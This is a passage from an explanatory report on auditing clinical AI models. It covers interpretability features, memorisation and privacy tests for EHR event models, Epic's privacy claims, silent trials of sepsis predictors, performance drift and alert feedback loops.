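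Readable names can also come from the design of the method. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* describes an SAE for intensive-care measurements that gives each feature a few time windows and a small set of variables, and encourages it to stay within one organ system. Four clinicians rated a sample of 30 labels, also written by a language model, and the average ratings were between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5. The time windows and the grouping by organ system made the features easier to read without making them more faithful to the model. Removing both hardly changed how well the features accounted for predictions, but lowered a measure of how far features stayed within one system from 91.9% to 36.9%.

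The same paper tested explanations of individual predictions. Clinicians and a language-model judge preferred feature-based explanations to attribution-based ones for their reasoning about clinical concepts, but rated the two about equally for faithfulness. Without the feature labels, most of the advantage disappeared.

Reading text does not fully protect against this problem either, because a language model can apparently find a theme in almost any collection of passages. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that automatic explanations of features often scored about as well for language models with random parameters as for trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues fixed parts of their SAEs at random values and still got an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 after full training.

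Because event models have a small vocabulary, an analyst can calculate which codes usually appear with each code, and can change a date or a diagnosis without rewriting a sentence around it. Neither is easy with prose. But a person reading prose may notice something that no code records, such as a doctor's doubt about a diagnosis.

### Data with an answer key

Protein models offer a better test because biologists have already labelled many of the patterns a feature might represent. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a small version of the protein sequence model ESM-2 and compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a curated database that marks binding sites and other parts of proteins. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched a biological concept, compared with at most 46 neurons.

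They then shuffled the model's parameters and repeated the analysis. Hundreds of features still matched single amino acids, but none matched a biological concept. The comparison separates what the network learned from what was already visible in its input. The same test would take little compute on models as small as FlatASCEND, and would show whether a feature like "reflux with gastritis" depends on training.

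Some apparent errors were gaps in the database. One feature was highly active on a protein that lacked a label for a short pattern called a Nudix box, and a second database confirmed that the protein has one. Features could also be used to steer the model's predictions. Some features detect glycine, an amino acid, when it appears at every third position. Strengthening one of these features at a single glycine made the model more likely to predict another glycine three positions later.

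Fewer than 20% of the features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so most needed another kind of evidence. Simon and Zou had a language model describe 1,200 features and then use the descriptions to predict how active each would be on new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction*, which studied small antibodies, reports that naming features still depends heavily on manual work by experts. In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) use features to suggest hypotheses about biology, a more modest aim than explaining it fully.

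Features from models of heart traces can also be checked against known values, because software can measure the heart rate or the width of a wave directly. *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan, 2026) trained 450 SAEs on six such models and looked for the feature that best tracked each of 49 measurements. ECG-JEPA came first on this test, with an average correlation of 0.35. HuBERT-ECG, whose states the SAEs reconstructed best, came fifth with 0.27, and ECG-FM had the most reproducible features. The same three models led on a second set of 100,000 traces. Trained features beat random directions by only 0.03 to 0.09 in correlation, so much of the apparent match did not depend on training the SAEs.

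*CADENCE* (2026) highlights the stretch of a heart trace where a feature is active, such as an extra heartbeat or the quivering baseline of atrial fibrillation, so a cardiologist can also check the feature by eye, much as a reader checks passages of text. A feature built from many voltage readings may therefore be easier to name than one built from codes. Health records have no equivalent of Swiss-Prot or a measured wave, because a code book defines each code but not the patterns among them.

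### Features as leads for an overseer

So far, features have been most useful to overseers as a source of suspicions to check. Antal and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise people whose depression had resisted treatment, judged by repeated changes of antidepressant. It used the states as the SAE had reconstructed them. Because the decoder only multiplies and adds, they could rewrite the classifier's score exactly in terms of features:

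weight of a feature = q · d

Here q is the classifier's list of weights and d is the feature's direction. Of the ten features selected for display, several had plausible meanings, such as anxiety and obesity. Another reflected diagnoses recorded in primary care, and another those dated from 1997 to 2005. A hospital with different records would have good reason to retest the classifier before using it. However, the classifier was weak, with an AUROC of 0.643, and the primary-care feature appeared in only one of the three SAE runs.

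A suspicious feature may also turn out to be harmless. Antal and colleagues steered the asthma, reflux and appendicitis features but not the one for 1 July, so its effect on predictions is unknown. Shmatko and colleagues exposed Delphi-2M's septicaemia artefact without an SAE, using a comparison that directly measured the effect on risk. But they had to think of that comparison first, whereas an atlas can reveal a pattern that nobody had thought to test.

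The event models in the FlatASCEND and TRAIL-UKB experiments are far smaller than the largest Comet model. Applying the method to Comet would require access to its internal states as well as its predictions. Epic could do this, but a hospital that receives only predicted risks or summaries of timelines could not.

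## Testing whether a model has memorised patients

An event model may also have memorised facts about individual people in its training data. Suppose someone enters part of a neighbour's medical history and the model writes a timeline that includes HIV. The model may be repeating the neighbour's own record, which would be a leak of training data, or it may have inferred HIV from the other codes, as its developers built it to do. The neighbour may object to both, but only the first is memorisation. A tester can check for memorisation by prompting the model, without access to its internal states.

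### Verbatim text and predictable care

A language model is usually judged to have memorised rare text if it can reproduce it word for word. A tester enters the start of a training passage and checks whether the model continues it exactly. If the passage ends in a ten-digit phone number and the model gets it right, this is unlikely to be luck, since a random guess has a one in ten billion chance of being correct.

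In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) further trained a language model on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family practices. They then gave it a patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor and practice location, which anyone with an appointment reminder might know. In 95.9% of attempts, the model wrote a note containing at least 30 consecutive tokens from that patient's real notes.

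Even with text, counting exact matches overstates how much a model has memorised about individual patients. Of the matching tokens, 36% came from templates such as "Negative for chest pain", and 45% of the matching passages also appeared in other patients' notes. Ronaghi and colleagues therefore added a comparison with similar patients whose notes the model had not been trained on. Given the same five facts, the AUROC for identifying who had had an abortion was 0.91 among training patients, 0.29 higher than among the comparison patients. With only public facts such as age and occupation, there was no meaningful difference between the groups.

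Exact matches are even weaker evidence of memorisation in an event model. Given the record of the invented patient with diabetes up to the moment before the drug order, a model might continue with the three tokens for metformin, the end of the visit, a gap of 3–6 months, a new office visit, family medicine and another haemoglobin A1c test. All eight tokens would match her record. But a great many people with diabetes follow this course, so a model that had never been trained on her record could produce the same tokens.

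Memorisation is therefore what a model retains about particular training patients beyond what general medical patterns would predict. MIT News describes it as drawing on a single patient's record instead of many. A tester can estimate it by subtraction:

memorisation gap = success on training patients − success on similar patients held out of training

### Two suspicious predictions

*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested EHRMamba2, an event model trained on MIMIC-IV. The researchers removed codes for sensitive diagnoses from patients' histories, had the model simulate timelines, and flagged a patient if a sensitive diagnosis appeared in more than 30% of that patient's simulated timelines.

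One flagged history included a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV. Tonekaboni and colleagues regard this as reasonable medical inference, because low counts are common in people with HIV. In another, a 48-year-old came to the emergency department with a history of falls and went home soon afterwards. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of the timelines, although the prompt contained no clear sign of it.

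The second case needs investigation, but it is weak evidence of memorisation. Drinking causes falls, so the model may have learned a general association. The figure is only just above the threshold, and with 200 timelines its standard error would be about 3 percentage points. A tester could look for held-out patients with similar short visits after falls. If the model predicted alcohol abuse about as often for them, the 31% would not suggest memorisation, but if it predicted alcohol abuse in only 5% of their timelines, the 48-year-old's record would be a likely source.

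### Six tests

These cases come from the second of six tests that Tonekaboni and colleagues propose. All six require only prompts and the model's outputs, which for some tests include its probabilities or the list of numbers that summarises a history.

| Test | What the tester does | Result for EHRMamba2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Trajectory | Compares generated codes with the patient's real ones | Longer prompts gave closer matches |
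| 2. Sensitivity | Removes a sensitive diagnosis from the prompt and checks whether the model predicts it | Longer prompts gave better predictions |
| 3. Probing | Trains a classifier to find sensitive diagnoses in the model's summary of a history | AUROC of 0.50 to 0.57 |
| 4. Membership | Tries to tell training patients from others by the model's confidence | No significant difference |
| 5. Perturbation | Changes the patient's age and repeats a suspicious prediction | Predictions were similar at nearby ages |
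| 6. Subgroups | Repeats the tests on people who are easier to identify | Two rare codes raised concern |

The first test requires a way to measure how similar two sequences of codes are. Tonekaboni and colleagues chose a measure that treats two antibiotics as more similar than an antibiotic and a painkiller, and that penalises events at the wrong time. They applied it to 100 predicted codes for each of about 3,000 training patients. The closest matches were mostly routine laboratory codes, often with normal values. Close matches can therefore be harmless, and one correct, damaging diagnosis could still appear in a sequence that matches poorly overall.

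The second test looks for those diagnoses directly. The table shows the model's AUROC for predicting them from different amounts of history.

| Prompt | Infectious disease | Substance abuse | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 0.548 | 0.622 | 0.604 |
| First 10 codes | 0.672 | 0.706 | 0.669 |
| First 20 codes | 0.697 | 0.719 | 0.681 |
| First 50 codes | 0.742 | 0.751 | 0.724 |

Given age alone, the model didn't pass the 30% threshold for any patient. Given 50 codes, it passed the threshold 387 times across the three categories, and about 64% of those predictions were correct. Tonekaboni and colleagues interpret the trend as a growing privacy risk. But 50 codes also contain more medical evidence than 10, so a model that had memorised nobody should improve in the same way. The table can't distinguish between these two explanations without figures for held-out patients.

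Some attacks need long prompts, but according to Digital Health Insights, the researchers point out that someone who already knows the dates and values of several laboratory tests may have little need of the model. This is less reassuring if the attacker knows about a patient's ordinary care and wants to learn about one stigmatised diagnosis.

The probing result is also hard to interpret, because the probes were weak and would probably have missed memorised facts. The model's own timelines predicted these diagnoses with an AUROC above 0.7 from 50 codes, so its internal states presumably held useful medical information, but the probes found hardly any of it. Several had an AUROC of exactly 0.500 and an F1 score of zero, as would happen if they predicted "no" for every patient.

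For the membership test, the tester supplied up to 1,024 tokens of a patient's history and examined the tokens the model gave the lowest probabilities. A model should give higher probabilities to unusual events in a record if it was trained on that record. Scores for 10,000 samples from the training and test groups overlapped almost entirely. If the test had worked, it could have revealed where someone received care, even without revealing a new diagnosis.

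The perturbation test changes a personal detail, such as age, and keeps the other codes the same. For one patient with hepatitis C and another with alcohol abuse, the model made similar predictions when the age was changed slightly, which suggests it had learned a general pattern rather than memorised the patients. In an artificial example, Tonekaboni and colleagues built a model that always produced a rare digit after a sequence starting with 0 and 1. Changing the first digit cut the share of outputs with the rare digit from 100% to about 2.5%, so the test can expose a memorised rule.

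Tonekaboni and colleagues treat a large change in a model's prediction after a small edit to the record as a sign of memorisation, but in real records a sound medical prediction can also depend on age. Conversely, a model might recognise a patient from ten unusual codes and ignore the age. Editing the age would then leave the prediction unchanged, and the test would not detect the memorisation.

The last test covers people over 85 and people with a diagnosis or procedure that appears only once in the training data. It flagged no one over 85. Among the rare codes, only those for sedative dependence and a mild manic episode caused concern. Both already record a substance or mental health problem, so a related prediction reveals little new.

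### The same tests with held-out patients

In November 2026, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues added the missing comparison in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on data from 228,508 MIMIC-IV patients and tested it at three stages of training.

The reconstruction test used 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients, each with at least 500 tokens. The model received up to 400 tokens and had to write the next 100, choosing the most probable token each time. Its accuracy rose with more history in both groups. With 320 to 400 tokens of history, it was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate on training patients than on held-out patients at the two later stages, a difference of less than one correct token in 100.

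Stibbe and colleagues then tested whether the model had memorised diagnoses of depression, which appeared in about 12% of patients' records. They took 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with the diagnosis, and gave the model the shortest opening of each history that matched no other training patient. Such an opening identifies the person but contains few medical clues. The model wrote 20 continuations of each opening.

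At the stage with the best validation loss, depression appeared in 16.4% of continuations for training patients with a depression code, 16.8% for held-out patients with one, and 11.0% for training patients without one. At these rates, a single continuation that mentions depression raises the probability that a training patient has the diagnosis from about 12% to about 17%. For a held-out patient, the probability rises to about 16%, so almost all of this small gain comes from general patterns.

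### Random labels planted in the training data

A difference between training and held-out patients is easier to interpret if the fact being tested is unrelated to medicine. To create such a fact, Stibbe and colleagues added a random label, A or B, to the end of every patient's record. They then trained a second model on the altered data. Testers call a planted item like this a canary.

Labels A and B are assigned at random, so a model cannot predict them from medical patterns it has learned, such as diabetes often leading to metformin. A patient with heart failure, for example, is as likely to receive A as B. If the model can recover the labels of training patients from their histories, it must have retained something about those particular patients. Its AUROC should be 0.5 for held-out patients, who also have random labels but were not in the training data.

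Stibbe and colleagues scored each patient as follows:

memorisation score = 2 × σ(z for the assigned label − z for the other label) − 1

Here z is the model's raw output for a label, and σ turns the difference between the two labels' outputs into a probability. A score of 0 means the model has no preference, 1 means it is certain of the correct (assigned) label, and −1 means it is certain of the wrong one. If the raw outputs are 1.2 for the assigned label and 1.0 for the other, the assigned label has a probability of 55% and the score is 0.10.

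| Model | AUROC, training patients | AUROC, held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| Best validation loss | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| End of training | 0.548 | 0.498 |
| Deliberately overfit on 1,000 patients | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The 0.549 is a real effect (95% interval 0.547 to 0.551), but it would be of little use to an attacker. The average score was 0.008, which corresponds to a probability of 50.4% for the correct label. At the best stage, 30,529 training patients scored above 0.1 and 22,311 scored below −0.1, so the model was right about only 58% of the patients with scores this far from zero. Only two of the 228,508 patients scored above 0.5 or below −0.5, and the model was wrong about one of them.

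The overfit model checks whether the test can detect memorisation, because a result near chance could also mean that the labels were somewhere the network couldn't learn them or that the scoring program had a bug. Stibbe and colleagues trained a model on only 1,000 patients until it had memorised them, and the test then recovered almost every label. It still gave 0.500 for held-out patients, so its success did not come from some accidental clue in the histories. They also ran an overfit model through the reconstruction test, but report no such control for the depression test. The depression result is less secure because nobody has shown that the method would find depression in a model known to have memorised it.

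### How a leak could escape these tests

The depression test covers one common diagnosis and one kind of prompt. About a third of the patients with depression received their first code for it after position 1,000 in their records, and the model generated at most 1,000 new tokens, so some continuations may have stopped too early to include the code. The results also do not rule out a small leak, because at the best stage the 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.6 percentage points fewer disclosures for training patients to 1.6 points more.

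An average score can hide a few patients whose records the model has memorised. Suppose a model normally gets 40 of the 100 tokens right in the reconstruction test but has fully memorised 1 training patient in 100. The average rises by only 0.6 points, about as much as Stibbe and colleagues observed. The gap they found could come from a tiny benefit spread over all the patients or from full recall of about 30 out of 3,000. An auditor should therefore publish the highest individual scores as well as the mean, and check whether any held-out patients score as high.

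The extreme scores in the canary audit rule out confident recall of the planted labels for all but one or two patients. But each label occurs once per patient, while a chronic disease may come up at every visit, so a model that failed to learn the labels could still memorise a diagnosis repeated thirty times. In the language model that Ronaghi and colleagues studied, 37.5% of the revealing passages unique to a patient recurred in several of that patient's notes, and they think this copying probably increased memorisation.

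The model with canaries is also not the model a hospital would use. The two versions had nearly identical losses and average AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.817 on five prediction tasks, so the labels probably changed little else. Stibbe and colleagues accept that the result is only an indication for the original model, and want future tests to work on existing models without retraining.

These results also do not extend to every medical model. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) describes an evaluation of image generators in which more than 37% of patient records appeared to be memorised, and nearly 70% of the generated images were copies of real patients' images. Larger language models also tend to leak more training text than smaller ones, and the largest event models have many times more parameters than the one in the canary audit.

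### Epic's claim about its own models

*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes the latest Curiosity model, which is almost 90 times as large, with 4.3 billion parameters, and was trained on data from 172 million patients, now including children. In March 2026, before this model's release, Epic (2026) stated that Curiosity contains no identifiable personal information and that researchers can query it but cannot extract patient data. On another page, Epic promises insights "without compromising patient privacy" and points to de-identified data and the secure platform on which the models run.

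De-identification removes names and addresses, but a sequence of codes can still belong to only one person. The depression test depended on this, because Stibbe and colleagues could find an opening that singled out each patient. Nagarathnam and colleagues reduce the risk somewhat by leaving out procedures that occur fewer than 10,000 times, but their new tokens for birth weight, drug doses and body weight make the remaining records more distinctive.

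Access controls provide a different kind of protection. According to *Suicide attempt risk in autism*, a study that used Cosmos data, the research environment prohibits the export of patient-level data. The ban makes it harder for a researcher to take records away, but it doesn't show whether the model would reproduce one on screen.

The claim that nobody can extract patient data is about how the model behaves, and Epic has published no test of it. Waxler and colleagues tested how well the first models predict, and Nagarathnam and colleagues added tests for children and for deaths. Neither paper reports a test of memorisation or lists one as future work.

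The claim may still be largely true. The newest Curiosity model has about one parameter for every 67 tokens of training data, compared with one for every 6 in the canary audit, so it has less capacity to store each record. It also made only about two and a half passes over the data. If each training step in the canary audit used 128 full windows, as the published settings suggest, that model had made roughly 500 passes by its best stage and still retained very little. This is a good reason to expect weak memorisation on average, but it is weaker evidence about unusual patients. If the model exposed one training patient in a million, it would expose 172 people.

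Epic could check this without retraining the model. It set aside 19.1 million patients, so it could run the reconstruction test on far larger groups than Stibbe and colleagues had, and look for training patients whose records the model completes suspiciously well. A canary test of the current model would require another full training run, but for the next version Epic could plant random labels in a small share of the records before training starts, with almost no extra work.

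## Auditing a model in clinical use

A hospital that uses a model needs checks that its own staff can repeat every few months. Hospitals have long had such a routine, called clinical audit, for care given by people. Staff set a standard for some part of care, measure how often they meet it, find out why they fall short, change something and measure again. For example, *Sustaining a nursing best practice guideline in an acute care setting* compared 100 randomly chosen charts from each of two hospital units with five recommendations on managing pain.

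Staff can put a risk score through the same cycle. Suppose a hospital uses an event model to estimate each new inpatient's risk of serious kidney injury, defined as a doubling of blood creatinine, in the coming week. The software flags patients with a risk above 12%, and a pharmacist reviews their drugs and fluids. The hospital admits 10,000 people a quarter, and the software flags about 1,000 of them. The hospital first ran the software for a quarter without showing anyone the flags. Of the 1,000 flagged patients, 200 had the injury, as did 100 of the other 9,000.

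| Part of the audit | For the kidney score |
|---|---|
| Standard | 17% to 23% of flagged patients have the injury. The flags cover at least 60% of all injuries. A pharmacist sees 90% of flagged patients within a day |
| Sample | Every admission in the quarter for the counts, plus 100 random charts: 50 of flagged patients without an injury and 50 of patients with an injury but no flag |
| Reviewers | A kidney specialist and a pharmacist who had no part in building or buying the model |
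| Possible causes | Late laboratory results, missing codes, different patients, slow pharmacist visits |
| Possible changes | Repair the data feed, move the threshold, add pharmacists |
| Second measurement | The next quarter, against the same standard |
| Trigger for withdrawal | Fewer than 15% of flagged patients have the injury for two quarters running, or creatinine results stop reaching the model |

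With 1,000 flagged patients, chance alone can move the observed rate about 2.5 percentage points above or below 20%, so the standard has to be a range. Creatinine is a better outcome measure here than a diagnosis code because it can reveal a kidney injury that nobody coded, provided someone ordered the blood test.

The two reviewers also have to agree with each other. *Developing EMR-based algorithms to Identify hospital adverse events* describes one research team's plan to ensure this. The team's reviewers will practise on 25 charts together, then read another 25 separately. If their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, is below 60%, they will get more training and try again.

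### The medical algorithmic audit

Most of that table could also apply to an audit of hand-washing, but a model can fail in ways that no nurse or doctor would. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for finding such failures, adapted from a general framework for auditing AI. Its five stages are scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection.

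Scoping means writing down what the model is for and what benefit it should have. The kidney score, for example, is for adults on general wards and should reduce kidney injuries. If surgeons started using it to choose patients for operations, the auditors would treat that as a different use.

In the mapping stage, the auditors trace the path from the blood sample to the pharmacist's visit and list what could go wrong at each step. They rank each risk by how severe it is, how often it is likely to happen and how easily staff would notice it. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with an audit of a program that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The auditor scored severity from 1 (no injury) to 4 (possible death), and frequency from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The resulting number is only for ranking the risks, and Liu and colleagues warn against using it to decide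 whether a model is safe enough.

Next, the auditors collect the model's documentation, earlier test results, relevant data and, if possible, the model itself. Liu and colleagues think auditors can get most of the benefit of full access by running new cases through the model, which is encouraging for hospitals that use a vendor's model. They give access to the training data a low priority and ask instead for a datasheet describing how the developers gathered and processed it. That priority may be too low for an event model. Shmatko and colleagues needed UK Biobank's record of where each diagnosis came from to expose Delphi-2M's septicaemia artefact, and a datasheet would help only if its writer had thought to mention the gaps in the data.

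Testing starts with the model's mistakes. In the hip fracture audit, patients with abnormal bones or joints appeared repeatedly among the errors, so the auditor labelled all such patients in the data and found an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall. Auditors should also test subgroups chosen in advance. Liu and colleagues cite a model for detecting a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, whose AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without. A chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model did best on patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. The kidney score could have the same fault if it relied on orders for kidney specialists. Finally, auditors give the model altered or extreme inputs, similar to the edited histories used to explain predictions.

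During reflection, the auditors decide what to do. A developer can retrain the model, change its threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital can add human checks, stop using the model for some patients or withdraw it. Liu and colleagues point out that excluding a group of patients may leave them with worse care than everyone else. They also recommend considering "hard stop" thresholds, which are minimum levels of performance agreed in advance. If the model falls below one, the hospital stops using it at once. The kidney score's trigger is milder because it requires a second bad quarter.

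The hip fracture audit shows that the procedure can find a serious fault, but nobody has yet shown that hospitals that follow the procedure harm fewer patients.

### Silent trials and the Epic Sepsis Model

The 20% figure for the kidney score came from a silent trial, in which a model runs on current patients but clinicians don't see its output. This tests the model with the late results and missing codes it will encounter in real use, without affecting anyone's care. Hospitals often skip this step. The best-known example of what can happen as a result is the Epic Sepsis Model, a conventional risk model that Epic released in 2018 and hundreds of American hospitals adopted.

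In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays in the university's hospitals, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* gives the main results as an AUROC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 sepsis cases. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them timely antibiotics.

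Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in later tests of the same version. The lowest figure matches what Kamran and colleagues found when they counted only predictions made before doctors had acted, so part of the range comes from the scoring method. The model also performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

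Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can train on its own records. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report a silent trial of this version at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area health system. They trained the model on about 250,000 local visits and then ran it from March to August 2024. It scored every adult in the hospitals every 15 minutes.

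The results for the same model on the same 198,494 visits depended on the definition of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance. Under the research definition, with a threshold that balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of cases, and 11% of its flags were correct.

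The AUROC of 0.89 also overstates how well the model would perform for a ward doctor. More than two thirds of the visits were by people whom the emergency department sent home. Very few of them had sepsis, and they are easy to rank below the sick. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues used only predictions made before anyone had ordered a lactate test, a common first step when doctors suspect sepsis.

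In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied the second version at four other health systems, where clinicians were already receiving its alerts. They compared the systems at whatever threshold caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
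| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first at every site. But using another hospital's threshold could cause serious errors. Emory's threshold of 37, for example, would miss many more cases in Michigan. The alerts also remained a burden, since staff would have to handle 21 to 35 of them, depending on the site, to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

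The model was in use in these four systems, which may have inflated the scores. A patient counts as having sepsis partly because a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the diagnosis it is scored against. Wong and colleagues think the effect was small, since recorded sepsis did not become more common and the first version had already been sending alerts. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. The best time for a hospital to run a silent trial is therefore before staff depend on the model.

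By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version. More than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Performance after the launch

Dutta and colleagues detected no decline in performance, but they watched for less than six months. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models for 18 to 24 months after a large healthcare organisation put them into use. All four had passed their tests beforehand, and nobody changed the models or their thresholds during the study. The table shows AUROC and calibration slope (ideally 1) before launch, in the first six months and after that.

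| Model | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| A. Transfer to intensive care within a day | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B. Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C. Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D. Outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

In models A and B, calibration worsened within months while AUROC hardly changed, so a hospital that tracked only AUROC would have noticed the problem late. Kopanitsa describes early loss of calibration as the general pattern, but model D fits it less well. Its AUROC fell by 0.03 in the first six months and by 0.07 overall, the largest drop among the four models.

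Kopanitsa also looked for warning signs that can be detected without knowing patients' outcomes. The share of missing inputs rose over time, especially for recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished nursing forms. All four models were less well calibrated in periods with more missing inputs. Changes in patients' age and other demographics had almost no relation to calibration. These are associations at one organisation. But a hospital can easily count missing inputs every day, whereas confirmed diagnoses for model C took two to eight weeks.

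An auditor would have to adapt this check for an event model. Models like these four expect certain inputs, so software can count the empty fields. A sequence of events has no empty fields, so a patient whose blood results are late looks like a patient who had no blood test. The auditor could instead count the tokens of each kind per patient per day and compare the counts with those of earlier months.

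Intervention by ward staff may also explain the decline of models A and B. By the end, all four models were overestimating risk, but these two, the only ones that prompted staff to step in, did so the most. If staff prevented some of the predicted emergencies, the models would appear to overestimate risk even if they had not deteriorated. Kopanitsa acknowledges that a model can affect the outcomes used to judge it, but the study cannot separate this effect from that of missing data.

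### When an alert prevents what it predicts

Suppose the hospital switches on the kidney score's flags, and the pharmacists' reviews prevent half of the injuries among flagged patients. The next audit finds 100 injuries among the 1,000 flagged patients, which is 10% instead of 20%. The flags also cover only 100 of the 200 injuries that still happen, or 50%, compared with two thirds in the silent trial. The score fails two of its three standards because the reviews it prompted prevented injuries. After another quarter like this, the trigger would require the hospital to withdraw an alert that prevents 100 kidney injuries every quarter.

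Recalibration would do similar harm. If an analyst halved the predicted risks of flagged patients to match the new figures, patients whose untreated risk is between 12% and 24% would fall below the 12% threshold. Pharmacists would no longer visit them, and the injuries those visits prevent would return.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem and its opposite, in which a wrong prediction causes the outcome it predicted. In the paper's invented example, a model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood, only to patients whose predicted chance is at least 10%. The transplant patients therefore don't get ECMO, and they die. When the developers retrain the model on these deaths, it predicts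 a 0% chance of survival, and its predictions would look excellent in an audit.

One remedy is to keep withholding the output for a few patients chosen at random. If the kidney score's software hid the flags for 100 of the 1,000 patients, about 20 of them would have an injury, and the hospital would know that the score still worked. But about 10 of those injuries would have been preventable. The estimate would also be rough, because with only 100 patients the measured injury rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 28%. Ansari, Baur and Admon add that withholding a score becomes harder to defend once it is part of normal care (*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, 2026).

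Balcarcel and colleagues suggest trials that randomly assign whole wards or hospitals to use a model or not, much like the planned trial of prompts about opioid overdose. Such trials are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. A hospital could instead track the total number of injuries, which in this example falls from 300 to 200 a quarter. But the total could also fall because of the season or a new drug policy, and if it didn't fall, doctors might have ignored a good score.

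Giving the model the treatment as an extra input can make the problem worse, because an ordinary prediction model tends to raise its risk estimate when it receives a treatment code, as FlatASCEND did with insulin and blood sugar. For the same reason, an auditor cannot rely on an event model to simulate what would have happened without the pharmacist.

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that uses a separate estimate of how well the treatment works. For the share of flagged patients who would have had the event without the alert, it amounts to:

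corrected share = observed share + (events prevented per patient ÷ share of patients flagged)

The kidney score led to treatment for an extra 10% of all patients, and treatment lowered their risk by 10 percentage points on average. This prevented 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 events per patient. The corrected share is 0.10 + (0.01 ÷ 0.10) = 20%, the same as in the silent trial. A similar formula brings the share of injuries that were flagged back up from 50% to 67%.

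The answer is only as accurate as the estimate of the treatment's effect. If the analyst thought that treatment lowered the risk by 5 points, the corrected share would be 15%, and the score would seem to have deteriorated. Estimating this effect from hospital records requires data on everything that affects both who gets treated and who gets injured, and nobody can prove that the data are complete. Ansari and colleagues tested the method only in simulations. It also assumes one prediction per patient and clinicians who respond only to alerts. Epic's sepsis model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and doctors who read summaries of Curiosity's timelines would respond to more information than an alert contains.

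The kidney score needs a better withdrawal trigger in any case. The hospital could keep the trigger for missing creatinine results, which pharmacists can't set off by preventing injuries. If a low share of flagged patients develop kidney injuries, the hospital could investigate instead of withdrawing the score.

### Reading charts instead of transcripts

Someone who oversees a hospital's chatbot can skim yesterday's log for bad advice. The kidney score's log consists of lines such as "patient 4417, 16%", and nobody can tell from a line alone whether the percentage is wrong. Knowing whether that patient later had a kidney injury isn't enough either, because about 84 of every 100 patients with a true risk of 16% will have no injury.

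Clinicians therefore have to read patients' charts, whereas a chatbot's overseer would read transcripts. For each of the 50 injured patients the model did not flag, the kidney specialist and the pharmacist can find out what staff knew when the model gave a low risk, and whether the model's input included it. A nurse may have written that the patient had been vomiting for three days, which no code recorded. Or the creatinine result may have arrived an hour after the prediction. The hospital can fix the delay but probably not the missing code.

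The 50 charts of flagged patients without an injury help reviewers detect treatment feedback. If the pharmacist stopped a kidney-damaging drug for most of these patients, many of the apparent false alarms may have been successes. Reviewers couldn't be sure in any one case, but they would have a reason to doubt the 10%. At 20 minutes a chart, two people who each read all 100 charts would need about 67 hours in total.

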